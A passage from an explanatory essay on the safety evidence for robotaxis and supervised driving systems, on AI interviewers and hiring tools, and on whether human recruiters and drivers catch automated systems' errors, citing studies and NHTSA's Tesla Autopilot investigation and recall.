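At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance required without a death is 272 million miles, almost exactly what Waymo had driven by June 2026. But the *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a website aimed partly at lawyers, lists a fatal collision involving a fully driverless car in January 2025. A single death raises the requirement from 250 million to about 395 million miles, whoever was at fault. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it isn't a fair benchmark for city taxis, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistical test of deaths.

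Even a much safer fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet whose true death rate was half the human one would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. A fleet that was 20% safer would need more than 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of proving it. By then its software would have changed many times, and the early miles would be weak evidence about the current version. Waymo already combines data from all its software versions in one figure, because dividing the mileage would leave too little data for each.

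### Supervised cars need a different comparison

Waymo's record is not evidence about Tesla's FSD or other Level 2 systems, whose crash rates measure the software and the driver together. If the software alone would crash once every 10,000 miles, and an attentive driver prevented 99 of every 100 such crashes, the published rate would be one crash per million miles, a hundredth of the rate without the driver.

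Drivers may also switch the system on mainly where driving is easy. A fair test would compare the same kinds of drivers, cars and roads with and without the system. Even that test would show only whether a driver using the system is safer, not whether the software could drive alone. IIHS adds that supervising the system has its own risks, because monotony makes drivers less attentive and many trust the technology too much.

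### An experiment with AI interviewers

Researchers can randomly assign interviewers to job applicants, which they can't do with drivers and robotaxis on a city's trips. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, did this with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed an initial screening got a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. In every group, human recruiters then reviewed the interview and a test of language and analytical skills, and decided whom to hire.

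Of the applicants assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70% received an offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI. The AI group's rate was 12% higher, or about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

Lower standards do not seem to explain the extra offers, because the extra recruits were not more likely to drop out. In the AI group, 18% more applicants started work and 17% more stayed at least a month. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* also reports no fall in the productivity of the people hired. This suggests that the human interviews had led recruiters to turn down some people who could have done the job.

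The transcripts partly explain this result. The AI's interviews covered more topics, and applicants' answers more often had the features that predict an offer after a human interview. Recruiters gave fewer low scores and more medium ones, while the share of high scores stayed the same. The AI may therefore have done more to help ordinary candidates show they were good enough than to help find outstanding ones.

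Surveyed applicants also reported gender discrimination less often in the AI group (3.30%) than in the human group (5.98%). These reports reflect how applicants felt the interviewer treated them, so they can't show whether hiring decisions became fairer. But about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical difficulties. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

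*Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Chicago Booth's summary of Jabarian and Henkel's study, describes it as an evaluation of "machine screening". That is misleading, because the AI collected information and people judged it. Many employers now let software judge as well. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studies a set-up in which applicants submit answers online without meeting an interviewer, and an algorithm assesses them. Jabarian and Henkel's result doesn't support leaving that assessment to software. They cite other research in which adding algorithms to screening made hiring more successful, but their own experiment can't show how often a cutoff like the hospital's rejects the wrong people.

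The number of jobs also matters. The recruiters made an offer to anyone they considered good enough, so a better interview could lead to more offers. The hospital has only one payroll job, so a better interview there would change who is hired but not how many people are. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also points out that the experiment involved one provider, one labour market and one type of job. The recruitment company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

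### Who bears the remaining errors

A screening tool can make fewer mistakes than recruiters overall but more mistakes about a particular group. Suppose 1,000 suitable people apply for jobs, 100 of them with unusual job titles. Recruiters wrongly reject 30% of each group, or 300 people in total. The tool rejects 140 of the 900 applicants with ordinary titles and 60 of the 100 with unusual ones. It makes a third fewer mistakes in total, but applicants with unusual titles are twice as likely to be rejected as they were by recruiters. If many employers use the same tool, it may wrongly reject the same people repeatedly.

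Overall results can hide similar differences in real data. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies in a public employment service's partly automated system. Overall, the system appeared to treat groups equally, but the auditor found disparities by salary, by age and between people who belonged to several groups at once.

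Waymo's injury rate fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as for crashes between vehicles, so the company's gains don't appear to have put people outside the car at greater risk. This breakdown is stronger evidence than a single average, but it can't rule out harm to smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, that the published categories don't count separately.

### New errors and new conditions

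An automated system can prevent some familiar human mistakes and introduce others. In February 2026, Shepardson reported for Reuters that US agencies were investigating a Waymo that had struck a child near a school and robotaxis that had driven past school buses while children were getting on or off. Waymo's safety chief responded that its cars had a tenth as many serious crashes as human drivers over the same distance.

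Crash statistics only partly account for new types of error. The overall reduction in crashes already reflects any new error that causes one. But a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury rate. If all the cars share the fault, the danger can build up across the fleet before anyone is hurt.

The evidence is weaker for another suspected fault, that robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind IIHS's figures, found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Unusual braking may still cause some crashes, but it hasn't made rear-end crashes more common overall.

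A system's good record is also evidence only for the conditions in which it was used. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. Nobody could have predicted from its figures for city streets that its cars would enter closed freeway lanes. An employer takes a similar risk if it buys an AI interviewer because of results from Philippine call centres and uses it to hire nurses.

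More travel could also offset some of the safety gains. A robotaxi with an injury-crash rate 82% below the human one avoids 82% of a human driver's risk on each mile it replaces, and adds 18% of that risk on each mile that nobody would otherwise have driven. Injury crashes would increase overall only if robotaxis drove more than four new miles for every mile they replaced. Waymo's reply that total mileage would have to rise by over 80% understates its case.

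### What waiting would cost

Defenders of early use argue that demanding perfection also does harm. If average human drivers had covered Waymo's 271 million miles, they would have had about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo cites a modelling study by the research organisation RAND, which compared releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, earlier release prevented more harm.

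The argument is convincing for a system with a large, measured safety advantage. It is much weaker for one that is only slightly safer, because a company could need billions of miles of driving to show that its cars prevented any deaths. RAND assumed in its model that the cars were safer, which a regulator would have to verify.

Delaying automation does harm in hiring too. If the recruitment company had rejected AI interviewers because 7% of the interviews had technical difficulties, about ten fewer people in every 1,000 would have received an offer. But it could offer a human interview to the applicants who had those difficulties and keep using AI interviewers for everyone else. Waymo similarly kept its cars off freeways while continuing to run them on city streets.

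## Whether recruiters correct the tools they use

In the Philippine experiment, human recruiters made every hiring decision, and many employers say they work similarly. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The true share may be higher, since the ICO found that many employers didn't realise they were making automated decisions.

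A reviewer can prevent the harm from a wrong score only if five things are true:

1. The reviewer sees the affected applicant's file.
2. The reviewer has evidence about the applicant that doesn't come from the model.
3. The reviewer has time to weigh that evidence.
4. The reviewer is willing to disagree with the tool.
5. The reviewer can change the outcome.

All five premises have to hold in the same case. If each held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones did, all five would hold in about a third of cases (0.8⁵). At the hospital, the first premise fails for the office coordinator, who is ranked 400th, because recruiters open only the top 100 files.

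Gaube and colleagues list similar preconditions for human oversight, but they also require the overseer to interpret the evidence correctly, which the five premises leave out. A recruiter with the whole file, enough time and full authority can still misjudge an applicant.

### Over-reliance and justified trust

Over-reliance means following a tool's output when one's own judgement or the available evidence should have led to a different choice. A recruiter is justified in following the output if the tool has a better record than the recruiter on similar cases and nothing in the candidate's file contradicts the output. A recruiter who agrees with a tool 95% of the time could be over-relying on it or following it with good reason, and finding out which requires knowing when the tool was wrong.

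Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, gave online workers a task with known answers. The workers read eight short biographies, four from one occupation, such as surgeon, and four from an easily confused one, such as physician. They had to pick out the four from the first occupation. Some worked alone, while others saw a trained model's recommendations, which they were free to ignore.

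People working alone identified 52% to 61% of the right biographies, depending on the occupation. The two trained models identified 78% to 89%, and people who saw a trained model's recommendations identified 61% to 75%. The recommendations helped, but in every occupation people who saw them did worse than the model alone.

When a trained model was wrong, people accepted its recommendation 50% to 81% of the time. They would have made some of these mistakes anyway, since people working alone misjudged 39% to 48% of the biographies. They also rejected many correct recommendations.

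A review therefore has to pass a stricter test than catching some errors:

change in accuracy = share of recommendations the reviewer rightly overturns − share the reviewer wrongly overturns

Suppose a tool is right 85% of the time and a recruiter corrects half of its mistakes. Her corrections raise the accuracy of the final decisions by 7.5 percentage points. If she also overturns 9% of the tool's correct recommendations, accuracy falls back to about 85%.

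### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people go along with a racially biased tool. They analysed 1,526 scenarios completed by 528 participants recruited online in the United States. Each scenario described one of 16 occupations and presented five male candidates. Four were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was unqualified, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Participants had four minutes to read the CVs and choose three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

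The researchers simulated the AI recommendations. Every participant completed the first scenario without recommendations, then saw balanced, moderately biased and severely biased ones in random order. The moderate bias matched the bias they had measured in three real embedding models. In the severe version, the tool recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The table shows the results for well-paid occupations, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner.

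| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

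Participants showed no clear preference without AI. With moderately biased recommendations, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, and with severely biased ones they followed it about 90% of the time. Results for low-paid occupations, such as housekeeper and usher, were similar but slightly weaker. Some comparisons involving moderate bias were not statistically significant.

Distrusting the tool only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs when the tool recommended only non-white candidates. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4 points when severe bias matched a common stereotype, but by 49 points when it went against one. People may resist only the biases they recognise.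 Hiring experience made no measurable difference.

Some participants took an implicit association test before the task and others after it. The test measures associations people may not be aware of by timing how they sort words and pictures into paired categories, such as a race and a social status. Taking the test first increased choices that went against stereotypes, such as picking a Black candidate for a well-paid job, by about 13%. The evidence is weak because, although the order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, none of the comparisons between individual conditions was significant. Participants' test scores also didn't predict their choices, so if the effect is real, a simpler reminder about stereotypes might work just as well.

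The main limitation of the experiment is that the four qualified candidates were equally good. The researchers ensured this by having 40 other people rate the work histories and keeping the four most similar ones for each occupation. Following the tool therefore didn't mean choosing a weaker candidate, and a participant who saw no difference between the candidates could reasonably use the recommendation to break the tie. A single such choice isn't over-reliance, because nothing in the files supported a different answer. The harm builds up over many choices when the tool always favours the same group in a tie.

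The experiment is more relevant to applicants near a cutoff, who are often closely matched. It doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly stronger candidate because a tool recommended someone else. The researchers discarded 15% of the original scenarios because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate, so the results come from fairly attentive people.

Those participants were not professional recruiters, but a study of professionals had a similar result. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and found they followed a discriminatory AI's advice as often as a fair one's. Changing the tool had more effect than relying on reviewers to correct it. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but didn't eliminate it.

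### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Evidence from recruiters' everyday work is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people to contact about each vacancy. An algorithm first recommends 100 candidates, and the recruiter can check that list before searching manually, or skip it.

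Kaya and Bogers measured the gender balance of the candidates at each stage:

ratio = share of women in the database who were selected / share of men in the database who were selected

A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to be selected. To get the AI's own result, the researchers took as many candidates from the top of its list as the recruiter contacted.

| Candidates | Average ratio |
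|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Contacted through manual search, with the AI's list skipped | 0.813 |
| Contacted through the AI's list and manual search combined | 0.854 |
| Contacted through manual search after checking the AI's list | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the AI's list chose a more balanced group from it than the algorithm's top picks, but a less balanced one than recruiters found by searching without it. They then searched manually, and those searches gave the combined process the best overall balance. Kaya and Bogers conclude that looking at the AI's list first benefited the manual searches.

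The study can't establish that influence, because the recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry. If they tended to skip the list for building trades, for example, their unaided searches would include fewer women even if the list had no effect.

The type of job strongly affects the ratio because the ratio compares the selected candidates with everyone in the database. Suppose the database has equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of the qualified electricians in it are men. A recruiter who chose among those electricians at random would have a ratio of 0.25 without treating anyone unfairly. Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by comparing candidates only with other people in the same job category. Men still had the advantage in about 85% of the 87 categories. In childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, the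 ratio was 0.73. Kaya and Bogers didn't report these figures separately for searches with and without the AI.

Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from recruiters, so they couldn't pick more women by name. Reading CVs more closely may explain part of the improvement. When recruiters searched without the AI's list, the ratio was 0.687 for candidates who appeared on their screens, 0.693 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted. The algorithm, however, may have learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photos.

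A better gender balance doesn't prove that recruiters corrected the algorithm's mistakes, since a balanced list can still leave out the best candidates. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired. It records candidates' replies, and candidates on more balanced lists gave no fewer positive ones, but interest in a job is weak evidence of suitability. The candidates hadn't applied for these jobs, so anyone the recruiter overlooked missed an invitation to apply, which is a smaller loss than a rejection.

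### When recruiters overrule a more accurate tool

For the experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job, and told them to consider only mathematical ability. The applications used data from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths skills, so each had a correct answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI tools. Those with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

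| Tool's accuracy | Recruiter's accuracy | Average time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| More than 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a good tool can make recruiters less attentive, so that they do worse than they would with a weaker one. The results for attention are fairly clear. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool. The results for accuracy are less clear, because the difference of one percentage point could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, the weaker tool's advantage was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

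Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the descriptions of the two tools also differed in wording. Recruiters read that the better tool had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had been performing "well" and made "some". The experiment can't separate the effect of these words from that of the accuracy figures.

Collins points out a much larger gap in the same results. The better tool alone was right 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. They followed about 74% of its recommendations, so they overruled it about 26 times in every 100 applications. For their accuracy to end up 11 points below the tool's, roughly 18 of those 26 changes must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and only about 8 can have corrected a mistake. Recruiters with the weaker tool overruled it about 47 times in 100,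 and their good and bad changes roughly cancelled out. These counts are approximate because they combine averages from separate statistical analyses.

The recruiters in this experiment were willing to disagree with the tool, but they had little information about mathematical ability and often disagreed in the wrong cases. This, rather than following the tool too often, was their main problem. Experience didn't solve it. With the almost perfect tool, less experienced recruiters did about 17 points better than similar recruiters without AI, while more experienced ones did about 11 points better.

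Collins argues that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That would have produced more correct decisions here, but employers would need to know that the tool is more accurate. Dell'Acqua had test scores for every applicant, whereas an employer rarely knows how the people it rejected would have performed. The accuracy figure also gives equal weight to inviting an unsuitable person and rejecting a suitable one. If recruiters mostly overruled the tool's rejections, they could have lowered total accuracy while reducing the harm to applicants, and the published averages don't show whether they did.

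### Recruiters' sense of control

Recruiters may not realise how much a tool influences them. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who used generative AI. Most felt that they alone made the hiring decisions, but many rarely checked the AI's work. One used an AI agent that had approved 15% of applicants, and said she could move them to interviews "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and had told the agent what to do. Another saw no need to double-check which applicants her filter removed.

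These recruiters also used AI earlier in the process to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and later to summarise interviews. One said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. This weakens the second premise. A hiring manager who reads an AI summary and scores it against an AI-written guide may feel that she is judging the applicant independently, although software selected the evidence she sees and the standard she applies. In one team, nobody noticed an inappropriate item in an AI-written scoring guide, and it led to inappropriate rankings of candidates.

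Other recruiters, by contrast, relied more on "gut instinct" and on whether someone would fit the company's culture, because they suspected that applicants were using AI to write flawless CVs. A gut feeling is independent of the model, but it isn't necessarily good evidence. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study also trusted their own judgement over a tool that was usually right.

Interviews with 22 people can't show how common these practices are. Surati and colleagues found most of their participants by messaging 560 people, and those who agreed to talk may differ from those who didn't. But the recruiters had little reason to exaggerate how rarely they checked the AI's work, which makes these accounts more credible than their general statements about being in control.

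### What could explain the different results

The Washington and Jobindex results conflict less than they appear to. At Jobindex, the candidates whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list were more balanced than its top recommendations but less balanced than those from unaided searches, as would be expected if recruiters corrected only part of the tool's bias. In Washington, participants' choices were also slightly less extreme than the most extreme recommendations.

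The evidence available to the recruiters probably explains much of the remaining difference. Washington's participants had to choose between equally good candidates, so the CVs gave them no reason to disagree with the tool. Jobindex's recruiters could run their own searches and find people whom the algorithm had ranked low or left out. They viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted 23 people. They also saw how candidates responded, while Washington's participants never learned whether they had chosen well.

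The information reviewers saw about candidates may also matter. In Washington, names and memberships in student and cultural associations made race obvious on the CVs, while Jobindex hid the most direct signs of gender. None of the studies varied these conditions separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested. A useful experiment would give professional recruiters candidates of clearly different quality, sometimes have the tool recommend the weaker one, and vary whether the recruiters could look for more evidence.

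In all of these experiments, even the most discouraging, reviewers could see the candidates the tool had not recommended. Recruiters who open only the files above a cutoff don't see those candidates, so they have less chance to correct the tool.

### How employers could design the review

A recruiter could read an application and record whether she would invite the applicant before seeing the tool's score, so that she has at least formed her own opinion. Surati and colleagues propose something similar, in which recruiters have to explain their reasoning before they see any AI content, but neither they nor the other studies described here tested it. At Jobindex, selections were most balanced when recruiters used the AI's list first and then did their own search. This is only a mild reason to doubt that judging first helps, because the recruiters chose when to use the list.

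Employers would also need a rule for when the recruiter and the tool disagree. Dell'Acqua's results suggest that employers shouldn't automatically side with the recruiter, and Peng's results suggest that they shouldn't automatically side with the tool. A second recruiter who hasn't seen the score could read the file, or the employer could get new evidence by giving the applicant a short work-sample test.

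Judging first helps only the applicants whose files someone opens. To reach the office coordinator, the hospital would have to sample the applications it would otherwise reject unread. If it picked a tenth of the 900 unopened files at random, she would have a 10% chance of being picked, and the recruiters would need about seven and a half hours at five minutes a file. Sampling just below the cutoff would probably find more suitable people for the same effort, because small scoring errors matter most there. But it would miss someone in 400th place, so the hospital would need both random samples and samples from just below the cutoff.

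The recruiters should not know which files come from the sample, because they may look for reasons to agree with the tool if they know it has already rejected someone. The hospital could mix the sampled files with those above the cutoff and hide every score. Sampling rejected applicants is the only one of these designs that addresses the first premise, but none of these studies tested it.

Asking recruiters to write down their reasons could make them think harder, and would let the employer check later whether their changes to the tool's output were good ones. Peng and colleagues suggest explicit justification as a possible way to reduce bias, but they didn't test it in their experiment. If recruiters have to give a reason only when they disagree with the tool, agreeing becomes quicker, and the rule may increase over-reliance. Employers could avoid this by asking for reasons whether recruiters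 agree or disagree, or for a random selection of decisions.

There is only indirect evidence that more time per file would help, though it seems the most obvious improvement. Every participant in the Washington experiment had the same four minutes, so it couldn't show the effect of extra time. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the recruiters who spent longest had the weakest tool, so the effect of the time can't be separated from that of the tool. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why gender balance varied from month to month, but they didn't test it. Extra time would also do little for recruiters whose files contain too little information, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment.

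Researchers did randomly assign other changes: a fairer tool, a more or less accurate tool, and an implicit association test before screening. Of these, the fairer tool has the clearest evidence of reducing bias, and it changes the recommendation before any recruiter sees it.

Whether a review can meet the fifth premise depends on when it happens. If the hospital samples its rejected files after it has made an offer, a recruiter may recognise that the office coordinator is suitable but have no job left to give her. The recruiter could help only by reading the file while interviews were still open, and only with the authority to add a name to the list.

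## Whether drivers and remote staff can step in before a crash

A driver who doubts what the car is doing may have two seconds to respond, whereas a recruiter who doubts a score can set the file aside and return to it later. Companies that sell or run driving systems rely on people in three roles, and each role fails in a different way.

The driver of a Level 2 car, such as a Tesla running FSD or the older and simpler Autopilot, must supervise the system continuously. A Level 3 driver takes over when the car sends an alert. Driverless Level 4 cars send queries to a remote worker, who may be a thousand miles away.

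| Role | What the person must notice | Prompt | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | A hazard the system has missed, or a wrong manoeuvre | Often none | Usually a few seconds |
| Driver who takes over on request | The request, then the traffic around the car | Alarm or message | Several seconds or more |
| Remote worker | The fact that the car's question is about | The question | As long as the car can safely wait |

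UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. Remote workers don't do emergency braking. When a Waymo taxi hit a child in Santa Monica, the car braked by itself. A remote agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Why supervision weakens as the system improves

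A supervised car crashes when the software fails and the driver doesn't correct it:

crashes per mile = failures per mile × share of failures the driver misses

Suppose the software fails once every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one failure in 100. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. An update cuts failures to one every 10,000 miles. If the driver stays as alert as before, crashes become ten times rarer. But someone who drives 10,000 miles a year now sees about one failure a year, and may stop expecting any. If the driver now misses one failure in 20, crashes only halve. If the driver misses more than one in ten, the car crashes more often than it did before the update.

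People miss things more often when those things are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. These percentages don't apply directly to drivers, who watch a moving road instead of still pictures, but a dangerous software failure is far rarer than one picture in 100.

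Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for four weeks and filmed them driving. Some of the volunteers had a Volvo that could control its speed and steer within its lane. At first, these drivers seemed about as attentive with the system on as when they drove manually. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, when the system was on. The group was small, and the drivers chose when to switch the system on, probably on easier roads. But easier roads alone wouldn't explain why the gap grew over the month.

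Eyes on the road don't guarantee attention either. Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can look straight ahead and still "be a million miles away in your head". She said the brain has little left to do once a system takes over the steering. This is her own summary of her research, but a device that measures only where someone is looking can't detect this kind of inattention.

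### How long drivers need to take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alarm or the hazard's appearance until the driver first brakes or steers. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Individual studies' averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or another device, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

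Some drivers take much longer to take back control when nothing is urgent. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph to resume control with no emergency ahead, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A system designed for the average driver would therefore not give the slowest ones enough time.

Drivers can respond quickly but still handle a takeover poorly. Christian Gold and colleagues gave simulator drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally handled the takeover worse. A driver can grab the wheel before working out whether there is a car in the next lane, so a quick first movement doesn't mean the driver understands the situation.

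At 67 mph, the car also needs about 2.1 seconds to brake for a stationary obstacle. With the average takeover time, the alarm has to sound nearly 5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, or about 145 metres away. For a driver who needs 10 seconds to take over, the distance is about 360 metres, which is further than many sensors can reliably identify an obstacle.

### How a car checks that the driver is watching

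The cheapest form of driver monitoring measures steering torque, the small twisting force a hand puts on the wheel. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car shows a message, then sounds a chime, and may finally slow down or switch the assistance off. Torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and someone who watches the road carefully but holds the wheel lightly may get a warning.

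Both problems appeared when Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS had 14 people each drive a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 attention warnings. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers typically nudged the wheel within about three seconds, which silenced the warning whether or not they had looked at the road.

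A camera facing the driver can estimate where the head and eyes are pointing, so it can detect someone looking down at a phone. It works less well if something covers the lens or the driver's eyes, and it can't detect the mental absence that Cummings describes. Cameras also help only if the carmaker sets strict limits. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards, including driver monitoring, in 14 partial automation systems and gave 11 of the systems its lowest grade.

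These studies show that warnings change what drivers do with their hands and sometimes their eyes, but the studies are too small to show whether warnings prevent crashes. The best-documented evidence on that question comes from crashes in which the warnings failed.

### What NHTSA found in Autopilot crashes

NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven crashes at places where emergency vehicles had stopped. When it widened the inquiry in 2022, NHTSA reported that most of the drivers appeared to have met the car's requirements for paying attention. In nine of the eleven cars, the driver had received no attention alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine drivers had received none at all since last switching Autopilot on.

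By August 2023 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes. It excluded 489 for reasons such as the other vehicle being at fault, Autopilot being off or there being too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible before each of the 109 frontal crashes that had enough data to measure this.

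| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. A driver with the average takeover time could have stopped from 67 mph in that time if something had prompted them to look up when the hazard appeared. But in the 135 incidents where NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked only in the last second, and 78% did not steer or steered only in the last second.

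In one of these crashes, in North Carolina in March 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have seen both the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

These figures come only from crashes and exclude drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time, so the 82% doesn't measure how often supervision fails in general. The crash sample is also incomplete, because Tesla mostly receives automatic crash data when an airbag or similar device has fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA did find that drivers could satisfy the monitoring system and still pay too little attention to prevent a crash.

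If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot stopped steering but kept controlling the speed. In another 55 of the crashes NHTSA studied in detail, the driver appeared to have switched off the steering this way without realising it. The car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane, and in 43 cases it crashed less than five seconds after the steering switched off. A driver in that position may be watching the road but wrongly believe that the car is still steering, a mistake engineers call mode confusion.

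NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems. The others it tested let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed lane centring by themselves. Autopilot resisted the driver's adjustments and then switched its steering off, which can discourage drivers from steering at all. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with such a permissive system. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver isn't in control. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the NHTSA document that closed the investigation, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

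### The 2023 recall and the doubts about it

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States. Tesla told NHTSA in its recall report that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It added that the driver is the operator of the car and must keep attention and hands on the task at all times. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring but agreed to add warnings, according to Electrek (2024).

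The remedy was a software update that made the attention messages larger and moved them higher on the screen in some models. It monitored drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on, and near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. To reduce mode confusion, the update also offered a setting in which turning the wheel cancelled speed control as well as automated steering, so that the car slowed noticeably.

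On the day it closed its old inquiry in April 2024, NHTSA opened a new one to find out whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of updated cars, with no reported injuries. The agency's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) breaks them down into nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental steering overrides, so all three earlier types of crash had recurred.

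Twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed, because it could have prevented many others. A fair test would compare crashes per mile in cars with and without the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage needed to do this. Two of the agency's other concerns don't depend on crash rates. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, its engineers compared the warnings before and after the update and found no difference in when they began. The setting meant to reduce mode confusion was also off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could change it while driving.

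Tesla answered in July 2024, but there is no public version because the company requested confidentiality for the whole response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update by January 2026, but this figure doesn't measure whether the update works. As of early December 2026, NHTSA did not appear to have closed the inquiry or published a conclusion.

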